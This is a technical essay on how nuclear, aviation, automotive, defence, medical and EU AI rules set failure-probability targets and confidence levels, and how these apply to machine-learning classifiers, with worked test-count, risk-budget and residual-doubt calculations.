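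Passing the tests isn't enough for approval. Without a strong justification, ONR lets a developer claim no better than about 3 failures in 10 demands for any computer-based system. Claiming a lower failure rate requires production excellence and independent checks, with test statistics serving only as supporting evidence. Where the most important safety functions need two different systems and one uses a computer, the other should work without a computer. ONR also restricts statistical testing to systems that act on demand. A continuously running image classifier would therefore not qualify unless the developer could define separate encounters and return the system to the same state before each.

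### Civil aviation

On large passenger aircraft, each catastrophic failure condition may occur on average no more than once per billion flight hours. Sassofia (2024), an aviation training company, quotes European guidance that uses this figure as an approximate value for "extremely improbable". The limit applies to each failure condition separately, so an aircraft with a hundred of them could have a combined rate of one per 10 million flight hours.

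The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, the American guidance, defines "average". Engineers predict how many times the failure will occur during the operating life of all aircraft of that type, and divide by the total flying hours. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, the total is 75 million hours, and a failure condition exactly at the limit should occur 0.075 times, so it will probably never happen. The figure is a prediction from design analysis, with no confidence level. The guidance also states that such numbers supplement engineering judgement and don't replace it.

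Engineers have to consider external events such as lightning, ice and bird strikes, but the FAA's definition of such events excludes sabotage and similar intentional acts. The one-in-a-billion figure therefore does not cover a classifier's failure rate under attack, although separate rules deal with aircraft security.

In this system, software gets a development assurance level (DAL) instead of a failure rate. The levels run from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software with no effect on safety, and they determine how rigorously the developer must specify, review and test the software. According to DO-178C, as Daniels and Tudor quote it, developing software to a given level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate". A safety engineer adding up the aircraft's risks is therefore not allowed to assume that Level A software fails less than once in a billion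 hours.

DO-178C gives no guidance on predicting software reliability because the methods its committee considered did not yet produce results "in which confidence can be placed". Ladkin also agrees with three practical reasons aerospace engineers have for avoiding such statistics: records are poor, the assumptions are too exact to meet in practice, and the statistics are easy to misuse. The FAA defines development assurance as planned work to establish, "to an adequate level of confidence", that the developer has found and corrected errors. Confidence here means an assessor's belief, and the definition sets no significance level (α) for it.

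A DAL is based on the assumption that engineers can specify what the software should do and trace each requirement to the code that implements it. Much of this traceability evidence doesn't exist for a trained network, because no line of code corresponds to a requirement such as "recognise a pedestrian in a dark coat".

Regulators also disagree about how much a DAL can support. Daniels and Tudor report that EASA, the European aviation regulator, won't accept development and quality assurance as the only protection against a common error that disables all flight controls. EASA promotes dissimilar software, in which separate teams write different versions, but the FAA takes a different view. The evidence for dissimilar software is mixed. In a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, separately written programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were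 independent. Hatton later analyzed the same data and found that a majority vote among three versions was still five to nine times as reliable as a single version.

### Road vehicles

ISO 26262 replaces SILs with automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), which run from A to D, the strictest. Random hardware failures, such as a chip or sensor breaking down, should occur less than once per 100 million hours at ASIL D and less than once per 10 million hours at B and C. The standard sets no figure for A. As in IEC 61508, software faults count as systematic and have no target rate, so an automatic braking system could meet the ASIL D figure even if its software failed to detect every pedestrian in a dark coat.

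The standard does attach a confidence level to its "proven in use" route, which lets a manufacturer rely on a component's record in earlier vehicles. At ASIL D, the record has to show a rate of safety-relevant incidents below one in a billion hours at 70% confidence. If there have been no incidents, this requires 1.2 billion hours of operation, because ln(1/0.3) is about 1.2. Reaching 99% confidence would require 4.6 billion hours.

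The 70% confidence level is lower than the 99% for Sizewell B, but it applies to a proven-in-use target ten times stricter than the hardware target. The same 1.2 billion hours would support "below 1 in 100 million" with more than 99.999% confidence, so a developer could describe the same record with either confidence level, depending on the target.

### Defence

MIL-STD-882E sorts hazards by how severe the resulting accident would be and how likely it is. Its example figures for likelihood refer to the whole life of an item:

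| Level | Probability over the item's life |
|---|---|
| Frequent | 1 in 10 or more |
| Probable | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| Occasional | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| Remote | 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 |
| Improbable | Less than 1 in a million |

A sixth level, "eliminated", is for hazards that no longer exist. The boundary of "improbable" corresponds to one accident in 10 billion hours for a vehicle that operates for 10,000 hours in its life, and one in a million hours for a device that operates for one hour.

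The standard uses these levels to rate risks, not to pass or fail a system. A hazard that could kill someone is still a medium risk when it is "improbable" and a serious risk when it is "remote", and a more senior official must accept a greater risk. The standard prescribes no confidence level for the probabilities.

Software again gets separate treatment because its failure probability is so hard to determine. The developer combines the severity of the possible accident with the software's degree of control to assign a level of rigour, much like a DAL, rather than a failure rate. A classifier that can trigger a potentially fatal action with no chance for a person to intervene belongs in the most demanding category, which calls for analysis of the requirements, design and code as well as thorough safety testing.

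MIL-STD-882E sets no probability threshold for "mission-critical", a label developers often give military classifiers. The term usually describes a function whose loss would prevent or seriously weaken a mission, whereas the standard uses "safety-critical" for accidents in the two most severe categories. A reconnaissance drone whose classifier misses a vehicle may fail its mission without endangering anyone nearby. If the same classifier also decides whether a landing site is clear of people, its errors are safety-critical as well.

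## What do the rules written for AI require?

Engineers can't trace a trained classifier's behaviour from requirements to code, which standards for conventional software call for. Checking that the tests have exercised all of the code also loses its value. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) points out that every input exercises every neuron to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage.

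The EU AI Act applies across many sectors, EASA's Concept Paper is preparatory work for European aviation rules, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles. For medical devices, ISO 14971 is the general risk management standard, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has published draft guidance on devices that use AI. Directive 3000.09 governs autonomous weapons in the US military.

| Rule | Robustness against attackers? | Sets a failure probability? | Sets a confidence level? | Who supplies the numbers |
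|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 2 | Suggests adversarial test cases | No | No | Applicant, subject to EASA's approval |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Mainly left to a separate standard | No | No | Vehicle maker |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Yes, "where appropriate" | No | No | Provider of the system |
| ISO 14971 | Only through the maker's risk analysis | No | No | Device maker |
| FDA draft guidance, 2025 | Lists altered inputs as a threat | No | No, but recommends confidence intervals | Device maker, subject to FDA review |
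| US Directive 3000.09 | Yes | No | No | Weapons programme and senior reviewers |

### European aviation

On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI. EASA presents it as aviation's response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal covers AI that assists people or works alongside them. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet published its responses when *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) appeared in September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

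The framework requires more assurance work for riskier systems. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA classifies systems by their level of authority and also considers their effect on safety. In a summary for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) lists robustness testing among the evidence to expect but gives no failure rate. It suggests that regulators ask how the applicant verified that the model works "at an appropriate level of performance", which leaves the applicant and the regulator to agree on what is appropriate.

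EASA's Concept Paper sets out the more detailed technical objectives. Issue 2 dates from March 2024. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 3, which extends Issue 2 to cover reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that may operate with no human user present. Consultation on the proposal ended on 12 August 2026.

Three objectives in Issue 2 directly concern robustness. EASA expects the applicant to verify "the stability of the trained model" across the whole operational design domain, which is the set of conditions the developer designed the system for. The applicant should also verify "the robustness of the trained model in adverse conditions" and check "the anticipated generalisation bounds using the test data set". None of these objectives sets a numerical threshold. The operational design domain also lists the conditions a system may meet without giving their frequency,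 which is needed to calculate a failure probability. For example, a domain that includes night driving could describe a car driven at night once a year or every day.

For the robustness objective, EASA suggests testing unusual conditions such as snow and fog, inputs from outside the expected distribution, and "adversarial" cases, which it loosely describes as cases that aren't based on the requirements but may affect the system's expected behaviour. An applicant could use an optimisation tool to imitate an attacker, then add the inputs it finds to the training data. The text sets no perturbation radius, minimum attack strength or number of inputs, so an applicant could submit adversarial test cases after running either a weak attack on ten images or AutoAttack on 10,000. For later tests of the version that will run on the aircraft, EASA again suggests bad weather and unexpected inputs but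 omits the adversarial cases.

The generalisation objective comes closest to a claim about q. A generalisation bound limits how much worse a model can do on new inputs than on the ones used to develop or test it. For a test set of n independent inputs drawn from the operational profile and kept out of training, Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple version:

q ≤ test error rate + √(ln(1/α)/(2n))

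With 10,000 test inputs and 99% confidence, the last term is 1.5 percentage points, so a classifier that gets 2% of the test inputs wrong has a q of at most 3.5%. The objective doesn't set the confidence level or the bound, so another applicant could verify a bound at 90% confidence, or a much looser one. But EASA expects the applicant to update the safety assessment with the measured performance, and an inadequate result could still fail there.

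Other bounds use properties of the trained network, such as the size of its weights, and some of them are unreliable. The MLEAP consortium (Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis) spent two years looking for ways to meet EASA's objectives. In its final report, from May 2024, the consortium warned that networks that look better by some of these measures tend to do worse on new data. It also found no single method that could establish whether a dataset was complete and representative.

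MLEAP used numerical targets in three research examples. Its speech recogniser for air traffic control was to get at most 10% of words wrong, and its damage detector for aircraft inspections was to reach 95% accuracy. For the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, the target was complete agreement with the original lookup tables. EASA has not adopted these targets as approval limits. It has used the project's early findings in Issue 2, and EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the final report as support for its rulemaking.

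### The draft industry standard

Aircraft makers usually comply with broad regulations by following a detailed industry standard. The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International are writing the one for machine learning, ED-324, known in the United States as ARP6983. According to slides on the seventh draft, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It is also limited to DAL C and below, which excludes software whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous.

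The first issue of the standard does not cover information security, so a developer can follow it without showing that the model withstands tampering with its inputs. A separate report on information security is in preparation. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, lists both documents as still in draft, with a target publication date of 31 December 2026. The slides gave June as the planned publication date for the standard.

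The slides treat a deployed model as ordinary software, which is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. They also describe safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". These statements are compatible only if someone has written down an acceptable error. For example, a classifier that misses 3% of objects is correct if the requirement allows 3% but incorrect if it allows only 1%.

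*Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) shows how an applicant might supply these numbers. Helicopters have no sensor that weighs them, so Airbus Helicopters and the French research centre ONERA trained a network to estimate take-off weight from 14 flight measurements. They assumed DAL C and required an average error below 3% of the maximum take-off weight on the test data. They also required at least a 99% probability that the average error across the whole operational domain lies within 5% of the test result, which raises the limit from 3% to 3.15%.

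If the estimator's errors follow a normal curve centred on zero, about 1,500 independent take-offs are enough for that 99% claim. So few are enough because the claim concerns an average. An estimator that was exact in 99 take-offs and wrong by 30% of the maximum weight in the hundredth would have an average error of 0.3%, a tenth of what the requirement allows. Valot and colleagues also require the estimates to explain more than 80% of the variation in weight, but this estimator would explain 91% if take-off weights had a standard deviation of 10% of the maximum. A 99% confidence level is therefore a poor guide to how often the helicopter receives a dangerously wrong weight.

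Their requirements also define "robustness" narrowly, to mean that no allowed input can push the network's internal values out of their specified ranges, which protects against numerical overflow. A separate stability requirement limits how far the estimate may move when every input changes by the smallest step the computer can represent. Both are sensible for an onboard computer, but neither covers an attacker who alters a sensor reading by more than a rounding error.

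The FAA, the US aviation regulator, agrees on suitable evidence project by project. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, Collins Aerospace was among the first applicants, with a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins chose a DAL D function, in which the pilot makes the decision. The company described the network, its training data and its test results, and agreed with the FAA on how this evidence would demonstrate compliance. The agreement settles what evidence is enough for that function, but it gives no failure probability that the developer of a pedestrian classifier could use.

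Some developers try to avoid statistics altogether. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, argue that statistical testing alone can't meet EASA's objectives, because no finite test set can establish correctness over a very large input space. They worked with simplified versions of two aircraft collision-avoidance systems whose correct advice is stored in large tables. A neural network compresses each table, a program checks the network on every entry, and a small extra table stores the right answer wherever the network is wrong. The networks reproduced at least 97% of the entries, and the extra tables corrected the rest.

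The combined system is right at every point in the original table, with no q or α to estimate, but it isn't guaranteed to be right for inputs between those points. More importantly, the method requires a table of correct answers, and nobody has one for every image a car's camera might record.

### Industrial systems and road vehicles

ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, connects AI to the functional safety standards descended from IEC 61508. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Developers can apply existing safety standards to the first, need additional methods for the second, and have no known set of adequate methods for the third. The document discusses adversarial inputs but, as a technical report, contains no binding requirements. ISO and IEC are preparing a successor, TS 22440, to turn this material into requirements. For now, a developer working under IEC 61508 must still take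 the numerical target from the safety function's SIL.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 gives an overview, and Part 2, from 2023, describes how to use formal methods, such as proofs that the output stays the same throughout a stated region. The draft of Part 3 presents statistical methods as a complement to these proofs. The series helps developers measure robustness, but the user has to decide how much is enough. For example, a verifier can follow Part 2 perfectly and report that a classifier is robust on only 30% of test images, and the user must then decide whether a car may rely on it.

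ISO/PAS 8800, published for car makers in December 2024, covers dangerous behaviour caused by inadequate AI outputs as well as by development errors and hardware faults. It partly fills a gap in ISO 26262, whose numerical targets apply only to random hardware failures.

ISO/PAS 8800 sets no general limit on how often an AI system may behave dangerously. Under this standard, developers derive safety requirements for the AI from those for the vehicle. A related standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, and the manufacturer chooses the acceptance criteria and validation targets. For deliberate attacks, the main standard is ISO/SAE 21434 on vehicle cybersecurity. Engineers using it rate the feasibility of an attack on a scale from very low to high, but these ratings do not translate into a failure probability.

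### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". Machine-learning research treats both accidents and attacks as matters of robustness, according to *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), but the Act separates them. Its robustness requirement is that a system be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings. Its cybersecurity requirement includes measures, "where appropriate", against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which the Act calls adversarial examples.

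The Act does not define a radius, failure probability or confidence level. Robust networks tend to make more mistakes on unaltered images, so a provider may have to give up accuracy to gain robustness, and the Act does not specify how to balance the two. Read literally, "as resilient as possible" would favour the robust network, but "an appropriate level of accuracy" might rule it out.

The provider, meaning the company that puts the system on the market, has to resolve this. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to include the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested and that users can expect. A hospital buying a diagnostic system should therefore receive some statement about the system's robustness. But the hospital may not be able to compare two systems this way, because one provider could report robust accuracy under AutoAttack and the other performance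 on blurred images.

Harmonised standards could make such statements comparable. Once the European Commission has listed a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system that follows it is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have drafted prEN 18282 on the cybersecurity of AI systems and prEN 18229-2 on accuracy and robustness. Even when finished, these standards would be voluntary, and providers could demonstrate compliance in other ways. The Act also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, so agreed metrics might come before agreed thresholds.

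The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its high-risk requirements were originally due to apply from August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed amending both the Act and the EU's basic aviation law. Under that proposal, the requirements would apply by 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and by 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The Council gave the amended rules its final approval in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

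Article 15 does not apply directly to a car's automatic brake or an aircraft's landing system, because the Act leaves both to existing vehicle and aviation law. When the Commission writes new rules under those laws, it must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account, which is why EASA wrote NPA 2025-07. The Act also excludes systems used only for military purposes.

### Medicine and defence

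ISO 14971 requires medical device manufacturers to set their own criteria for acceptable risk and does not specify an acceptable level. ISO TS 24971-2, published in 2026, gives guidance on applying that standard to machine learning. Because it is only guidance, it does not replace the manufacturer's criteria with a common failure rate. A manufacturer of stroke-detection software, for example, has to decide how many missed strokes are acceptable, given the benefits of the device and the care patients would otherwise receive.

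The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends that manufacturers report performance with confidence intervals and examine results for different groups of patients. It also lists model evasion, in which an attacker alters an input to cause a wrong classification, as a threat to consider. The recommendations are not binding, and they set no universal pass mark for either the confidence intervals or resistance to attacks. A manufacturer could report 94% sensitivity on ordinary scans, with a 95% confidence interval from 91% to 96%, but those figures would not measure performance on scans that someone had altered.

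Military policy places more emphasis on attackers, since an enemy has a strong incentive to fool a targeting system. Directive 3000.09, which the US Defense Department revised in 2023, requires autonomous weapons to work as intended against adversaries who adapt and use realistic countermeasures. It also calls for realistic testing and for designs that keep failures rare and limit their consequences. Senior officials review many such weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive sets no maximum failure probability or confidence level, so these officials have to judge whether the evidence is adequate for each weapon.

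Britain's Ministry of Defence published its own directive, JSP 936, in 2024. It requires project teams to manage the risks of AI throughout a system's life, including security threats specific to AI, and holds named people responsible. It also doesn't set a common failure rate for all systems. A project can take likelihood categories from a standard such as MIL-STD-882E, but someone still has to estimate how often the classifier will fail when an enemy is trying to fool it.

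### Is the missing number a gap?

Levy and Perl argue that the missing numbers are a serious gap, because laws require developers to demonstrate acceptable risk without defining it or providing a method to verify it. They propose that a public authority set the maximum failure probability. This would separate the political question of how much risk to accept from the technical question of how much risk a system poses. Anyone could then challenge a certificate by repeating the test against the same published limit.

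If the rules leave the confidence level to the developer, decisions risk being arbitrary, and the more cautious company is at a disadvantage. Suppose two companies test equally good brakes in 3,000 independent encounters each, without a failure. Both promised a failure probability below 1 in 1,000, the first at 95% confidence and the second at 99%. The first has met its requirement, but the second needs another 1,600 tests.

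Levy and Perl cite aviation as proof that regulators can set such limits, but the example only partly supports their argument, because aviation sets its limits for failure conditions, not software. Their proposed method, RoMA, also excludes attacks, so an authority that adopted it would still have no number for adversarial robustness.

Requiring a specific failure probability might even do harm if nobody can measure it reliably. If a regulator demanded a probability of one in a billion today, a developer could satisfy the wording of the rule by fitting a curve to 1,000 samples and extrapolating, while a competitor who refused to extrapolate would fail, so the rule would favor whoever used the most optimistic statistics. This is a good reason to begin with low-risk uses, as EASA and the FAA are doing. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially accept no learned components at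 DAL A or B and will reconsider this limit as methods improve.

Such a limit on what a classifier may control partly serves as a numerical threshold. For the "major" failure conditions associated with DAL C, aviation guidance allows an average of about one occurrence in 100,000 flight hours. Demonstrating that rate directly at 99% confidence would take about 460,000 failure-free hours, compared with 4.6 billion for a catastrophic condition. The limit therefore reduces the evidence needed by a factor of 10,000.

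The rules can reasonably leave the threshold open for now because the methods are immature, but that doesn't justify letting developers make vague claims. A developer can already state the target failure probability, what counts as one use, the confidence level, the operational profile and the threat model. Valot and colleagues specified an error limit and a confidence level for a component for which no regulator had set a numerical requirement. If every applicant had to do the same, regulators could at least compare the claims and immediately see which ones didn't account for an attacker.

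## How are the thresholds chosen and justified?

A developer who states a target failure probability should be able to explain where it came from. The best-known target, aviation's one in a billion per flight hour, came from an accident rate and two rough assumptions.

### From an accident rate to one in a billion

British regulators derived the figure from their work on Concorde, according to the historical appendix to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024). In the 1960s they put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that the design of aircraft systems caused roughly 10% of these. They concluded that such accidents should happen less than once per 10 million hours in the new aircraft. To check a design against that total, engineers would have had to add up the probabilities of every hazard, which the regulators came to see as impractical.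 They therefore assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The hundred is a round number, and a thousand would have given one in 10 billion. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982, and the figure hasn't changed since.

The FAA keeps the one-in-a-billion threshold because aircraft designed this way have been acceptably safe in service. That is a good reason, but the safety record belongs to a whole design practice, in which no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable. A car maker that uses the same number for a brake with a single camera isn't following that practice, so it can't cite the record to justify the number. The FAA also warns that its figures are not accident-rate goals, and that a calculated one in a billion isn't enough if experience shows that the failure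 can happen.

### Tolerable risk

British limits on industrial risk have a more public origin. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, traces them to Sir Frank Layfield's 1986 report on the Sizewell B inquiry. Layfield recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk from nuclear power stations, so that the public, experts and Parliament could respond to them. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) applies the resulting framework to hazards in general.

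| One person's risk of death per year | HSE's guideline |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Unacceptable, with rare exceptions |
| Between that limit and 1 in a million | Tolerable if reduced as far as reasonably practicable |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable |

"Reasonably practicable" means a company must take a further precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. HSE also expects companies to follow established good practice regardless of their risk estimates.

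HSE justifies the figure of one in a million by comparing it with other risks. The risk of dying from any cause averages about 1 in 100 per year over a lifetime, so a further one in a million hardly changes it. Electricity causes deaths at about that rate but saves many more lives. The upper limits have a weaker basis. HSE derived them for the activities hardest to control, and admits that they "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, the death rate in British construction was 1 in 21,438, far below the limit for workers.

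HSE does not treat these figures as rigid. The risk of death from domestic gas was about 1 in 1.5 million, below the "broadly acceptable" line, but HSE still took enforcement action because some landlords were endangering their tenants by skipping cheap safety checks.

Suppose an automatic brake's failures may kill one pedestrian per 10 million hours of driving. If there is one car per inhabitant and each is driven for 300 hours a year, the average person's risk is 3 in 100,000 per year. That falls in the guideline's middle region, so the manufacturer would have to keep looking for affordable improvements. But in a country of 60 million people it adds up to 1,800 deaths a year, and HSE recognises that society can reject a total like this even when each individual's risk is low. At aviation's rate of one in a billion per hour, the same country would have 18 deaths a year, and the individual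 risk would be broadly acceptable.

### At least as safe as before

An alternative rule requires only that a new system be at least as safe as the one it replaces. The European Union's approval rules for fully automated vehicles take this approach. They let the manufacturer choose the measure of safety and give the example of one death per 10 million hours of operation, a figure estimated from accident data for current traffic. Comparing a new system with the existing one is attractive because nobody has to decide how many deaths are tolerable.

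That is also its weakness. The European Transport Safety Council objected to the draft rules, arguing that automated driving should help to meet the EU's road safety targets and "not merely continue the status quo on our roads". It wanted the minimum standard to cover serious injuries as well as deaths and to become stricter over time. It did welcome the comparison with competent, careful drivers, which is more demanding than an average taken from accident statistics that include drunk and exhausted drivers.

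The rule sets almost no limit on missed pedestrians for a brake that only assists a driver. A car without the system never brakes by itself, so a brake that misses half of all pedestrians is still an improvement, unless drivers start paying less attention. The rule is stricter about braking when nothing is there, because a car without the system never does that by itself. If the same classifier replaces the driver, it has to match a careful driver. If careful drivers fail to stop in one of 10,000 such encounters, the classifier's q may be no higher than that.

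### A risk budget for the brake

Engineers use a risk budget to turn a per-hour limit for the whole car into a target for the classifier. The budget divides the permitted risk among the parts of the system. All the numbers in the following example are illustrative.

Suppose the car may fail to brake for a pedestrian at most once in 10 million hours (10⁻⁷ per hour), and that it needs to brake for one once in 1,000 hours (10⁻³ per hour). In SMIRK, the classifier runs only after the radar has detected an object. This car also has a separate backup that brakes on radar alone, and the backup fails in one of 100 encounters. An accident requires an encounter in which both the classifier and the backup fail:

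10⁻³ × q × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁷

The classifier may therefore fail once in 100 encounters, which takes only about 460 failure-free tests to show at 99% confidence.

This calculation holds only if the radar works as well when the camera fails as it does otherwise. Heavy rain might impair both. If the radar always fails when the classifier does, it adds no protection, and the classifier alone must reduce 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁷.

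| Radar's failure rate when the classifier misses | Limit for q | Failure-free tests at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (independent) | 1 in 100 | 460 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 4,600 |
| Always | 1 in 10,000 | 46,000 |

The assumption about the radar changes the required number of tests by a factor of 100, while going from 95% to 99% confidence increases it by only about half. The FAA tells aircraft engineers not to assume independence. They have to look for equipment that could damage other equipment nearby, outside events such as lightning that could hit several systems at once, and shared mistakes in design or maintenance.

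The backup radar reduces the number of test encounters needed only if engineers can argue from the design that the two sensors fail for different reasons. With testing alone, a developer needs about 460 classifier misses without a radar failure to show at 99% confidence that the radar detects at least 99 of every 100 pedestrians the classifier misses. If the classifier misses one pedestrian in 100, collecting those misses takes about 46,000 encounters, as many as the strictest row of the table requires.

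Sizewell B's software had a modest target of 1 failure in 1,000 demands for the same kind of reason. Littlewood and Wright (1997) explain in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* that this was enough because the reactor had several other lines of defence, most notably a simple secondary system without software.

The limits in the table also depend on where the car is driven. A taxi in a city centre might have to brake for a pedestrian once in 100 hours, which would make all of them ten times stricter. The calculation allots the entire 10⁻⁷ to missed pedestrians. If the manufacturer allots half to ghost braking, the limit with an independent radar falls to 1 in 200, and the number of tests doubles to about 920.

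### Where 70%, 95% and 99.9% come from

The confidence level is less well justified than the target. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, point out that IEC 61508, in the edition they examined, never explicitly states how confident a developer must be that a system reaches its SIL. Different parts of the standard use different levels. It specifies 70% confidence for hardware failure data and operating history. One table gives 95% as an example of low effectiveness and 99.9% as an example of high effectiveness, while the annex on statistical testing uses 95% and 99%. These levels look like conventions. The nuclear regulator's distinction between 50% for risk models and 95% to 99% for safety claims is better reasoned, because it ties the level to how the figure is used.

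A reasoned choice would start from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let A be the harm from accepting a brake that misses its target and R the harm from rejecting one that meets it. Accepting the brake does less harm on average as long as the probability that it misses the target is below

R / (A + R)

Suppose deploying a bad driver-assistance braking system would cause 20 deaths, because it brakes for objects that aren't there and drivers become inattentive, while rejecting a good one would cause 5 deaths through delay. The formula gives 5/25 as the highest acceptable chance that the system is bad, so 80% confidence that it is good is enough. If the same classifier replaces the driver, and deploying a bad one would cause 495 deaths while rejecting a good one would still cause 5, the highest acceptable chance falls to 5/500 and the required confidence rises to 99%.

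Both kinds of mistake appear in the test itself. In the following table, the target is 1 failure in 1,000, the "borderline" brake fails exactly that often, and the "good" brake fails once in 10,000.

| Confidence level | Failure-free tests | Borderline brake passes | Good brake fails the test | A/R at which this level is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1,200 | 30% | 11% | 2.3 |
| 95% | 3,000 | 5% | 26% | 19 |
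| 99% | 4,600 | 1% | 37% | 99 |
| 99.9% | 6,900 | 0.1% | 50% | 999 |

At 99.9% confidence, the test rejects half of all brakes that are ten times better than required. A developer can reject fewer of these brakes by planning a longer test that allows one failure. At 99% confidence, such a test takes about 6,600 encounters, compared with 4,600 for a test that allows none, and rejects only 14% of these brakes.

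Repeated attempts weaken the stated confidence level. A borderline brake has a 1% chance of passing a test at 99% confidence, but if retraining after each failure leaves it no better, its chance of passing at least once in ten attempts is almost 10%. Littlewood and Wright therefore object to repairing the software and repeating the same test. An early failure is evidence of poor quality, so one of their rules requires a system that fails on its 1,000th test to pass 5,635 more, rather than the 4,602 required at the start.

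### Confidence and belief

The cost formula requires the probability that this particular brake is bad. A statistical confidence level describes the testing procedure, so it doesn't provide that probability. To find it, an assessor also has to judge how likely the various values of q were before testing.

Suppose that of every 100 brakes submitted for approval, 99 are borderline and one never fails. The 99% test will pass the perfect brake and, on average, one of the borderline ones. An assessor should therefore be only about 50% sure that a brake that passes is the perfect one.

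Littlewood and Wright work out the case in which the assessor considers every q between 0 and 1 equally likely before the tests. This assessor needs 4,602 failure-free tests to become 99% sure that q is below 1 in 1,000, one fewer than the classical method requires. The two kinds of 99% are still not interchangeable, because the close match depends on an unusual initial belief: this assessor was 90% sure that the brake fails in more than one encounter in ten. Someone who knows the developer's record will have a different initial belief, and therefore a different belief after the same tests.

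Even a genuine 99% belief gives limited assurance about future performance. Under the same starting assumption, 4,602 passes give a 99% chance that the next 46 demands will also succeed, but only an 82% chance for the next 1,000. Littlewood and Wright would prefer regulators to state requirements as the chance that a given number of future demands will succeed, because this describes how the system will perform in use. They call it "dangerously misleading" to treat 99% confidence as near-certainty and act as if q were 1 in 1,000.

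### Residual doubt

Bloomfield and colleagues ask how much harm the remaining 1% could do. Their assessor is willing to state a single belief, that q is below y with probability 1 − x, and nothing more. In the worst case consistent with that belief, q is equal to y if the assessor is right and equal to 1 if the assessor is wrong. The chance of failure on the next demand is then

(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

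For 99% belief that q is below 1 in 1,000, the doubt x is 0.01 and the claimed bound y is 0.001. The result is 0.01099, or about 1 in 91, and the doubt contributes ten times as much to it as the claimed bound.

Under this formula, an assessor who needs an expected q of 1 in 1,000 could meet that requirement with 99.91% belief that q is below 1 in 10,000, or with 99.9% belief that the system is perfect. For an expected q of 1 in 100,000, the belief must be stronger than 99.999%. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that real experts would express such confidence, or that anyone would believe them if they did.

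The worst case, in which the brake fails every time, is a very pessimistic assumption for a brake that has passed thousands of tests, because a brake that always fails would not have passed any. The seriousness of the remaining 1% of doubt depends on what the doubt is about.

| If q is not below 1 in 1,000 after all | Expected q |
|---|---|
| The tests were sound but the brake was lucky (4,602 passes, all values of q equally likely beforehand) | 1 in 4,604 |
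| q is at most 1 in 10 | about 1 in 500 |
| The brake always fails | about 1 in 91 |

In all three rows, the assessor is 99% sure that q is below 1 in 1,000, yet the expected failure rates differ by a factor of 50. Bad luck in sampling is a less serious concern than tests that don't resemble real use, since a brake can pass any number of daytime tests and still fail to detect most pedestrians at night. *Confidence* considers intermediate assumptions like the one in the second row, but warns that they are harder to defend. In *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues expect expert judgement to remain important because much of the uncertainty comes from gaps in knowledge rather than from chance.

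This matters because the risk budget multiplies average failure rates, so it has to use the expected q. Suppose an assessor has a prior that makes the 99% a genuine belief. With the independent radar, 460 tests support a claim of 1 in 100, but the worst-case expected q is about 1 in 50, twice the budget. About 770 tests would bring it within budget by supporting 99.9% belief in a rate no worse than 1 in 111. Without the radar, 46,000 tests support a claim of 1 in 10,000, but the worst-case expected q is still about 1 in 99. To stay within the budget, the assessor would have to be more than 99.99% sure. That includes being sure that the test encounters were the right ones, which more encounters of the same kind can't establish.

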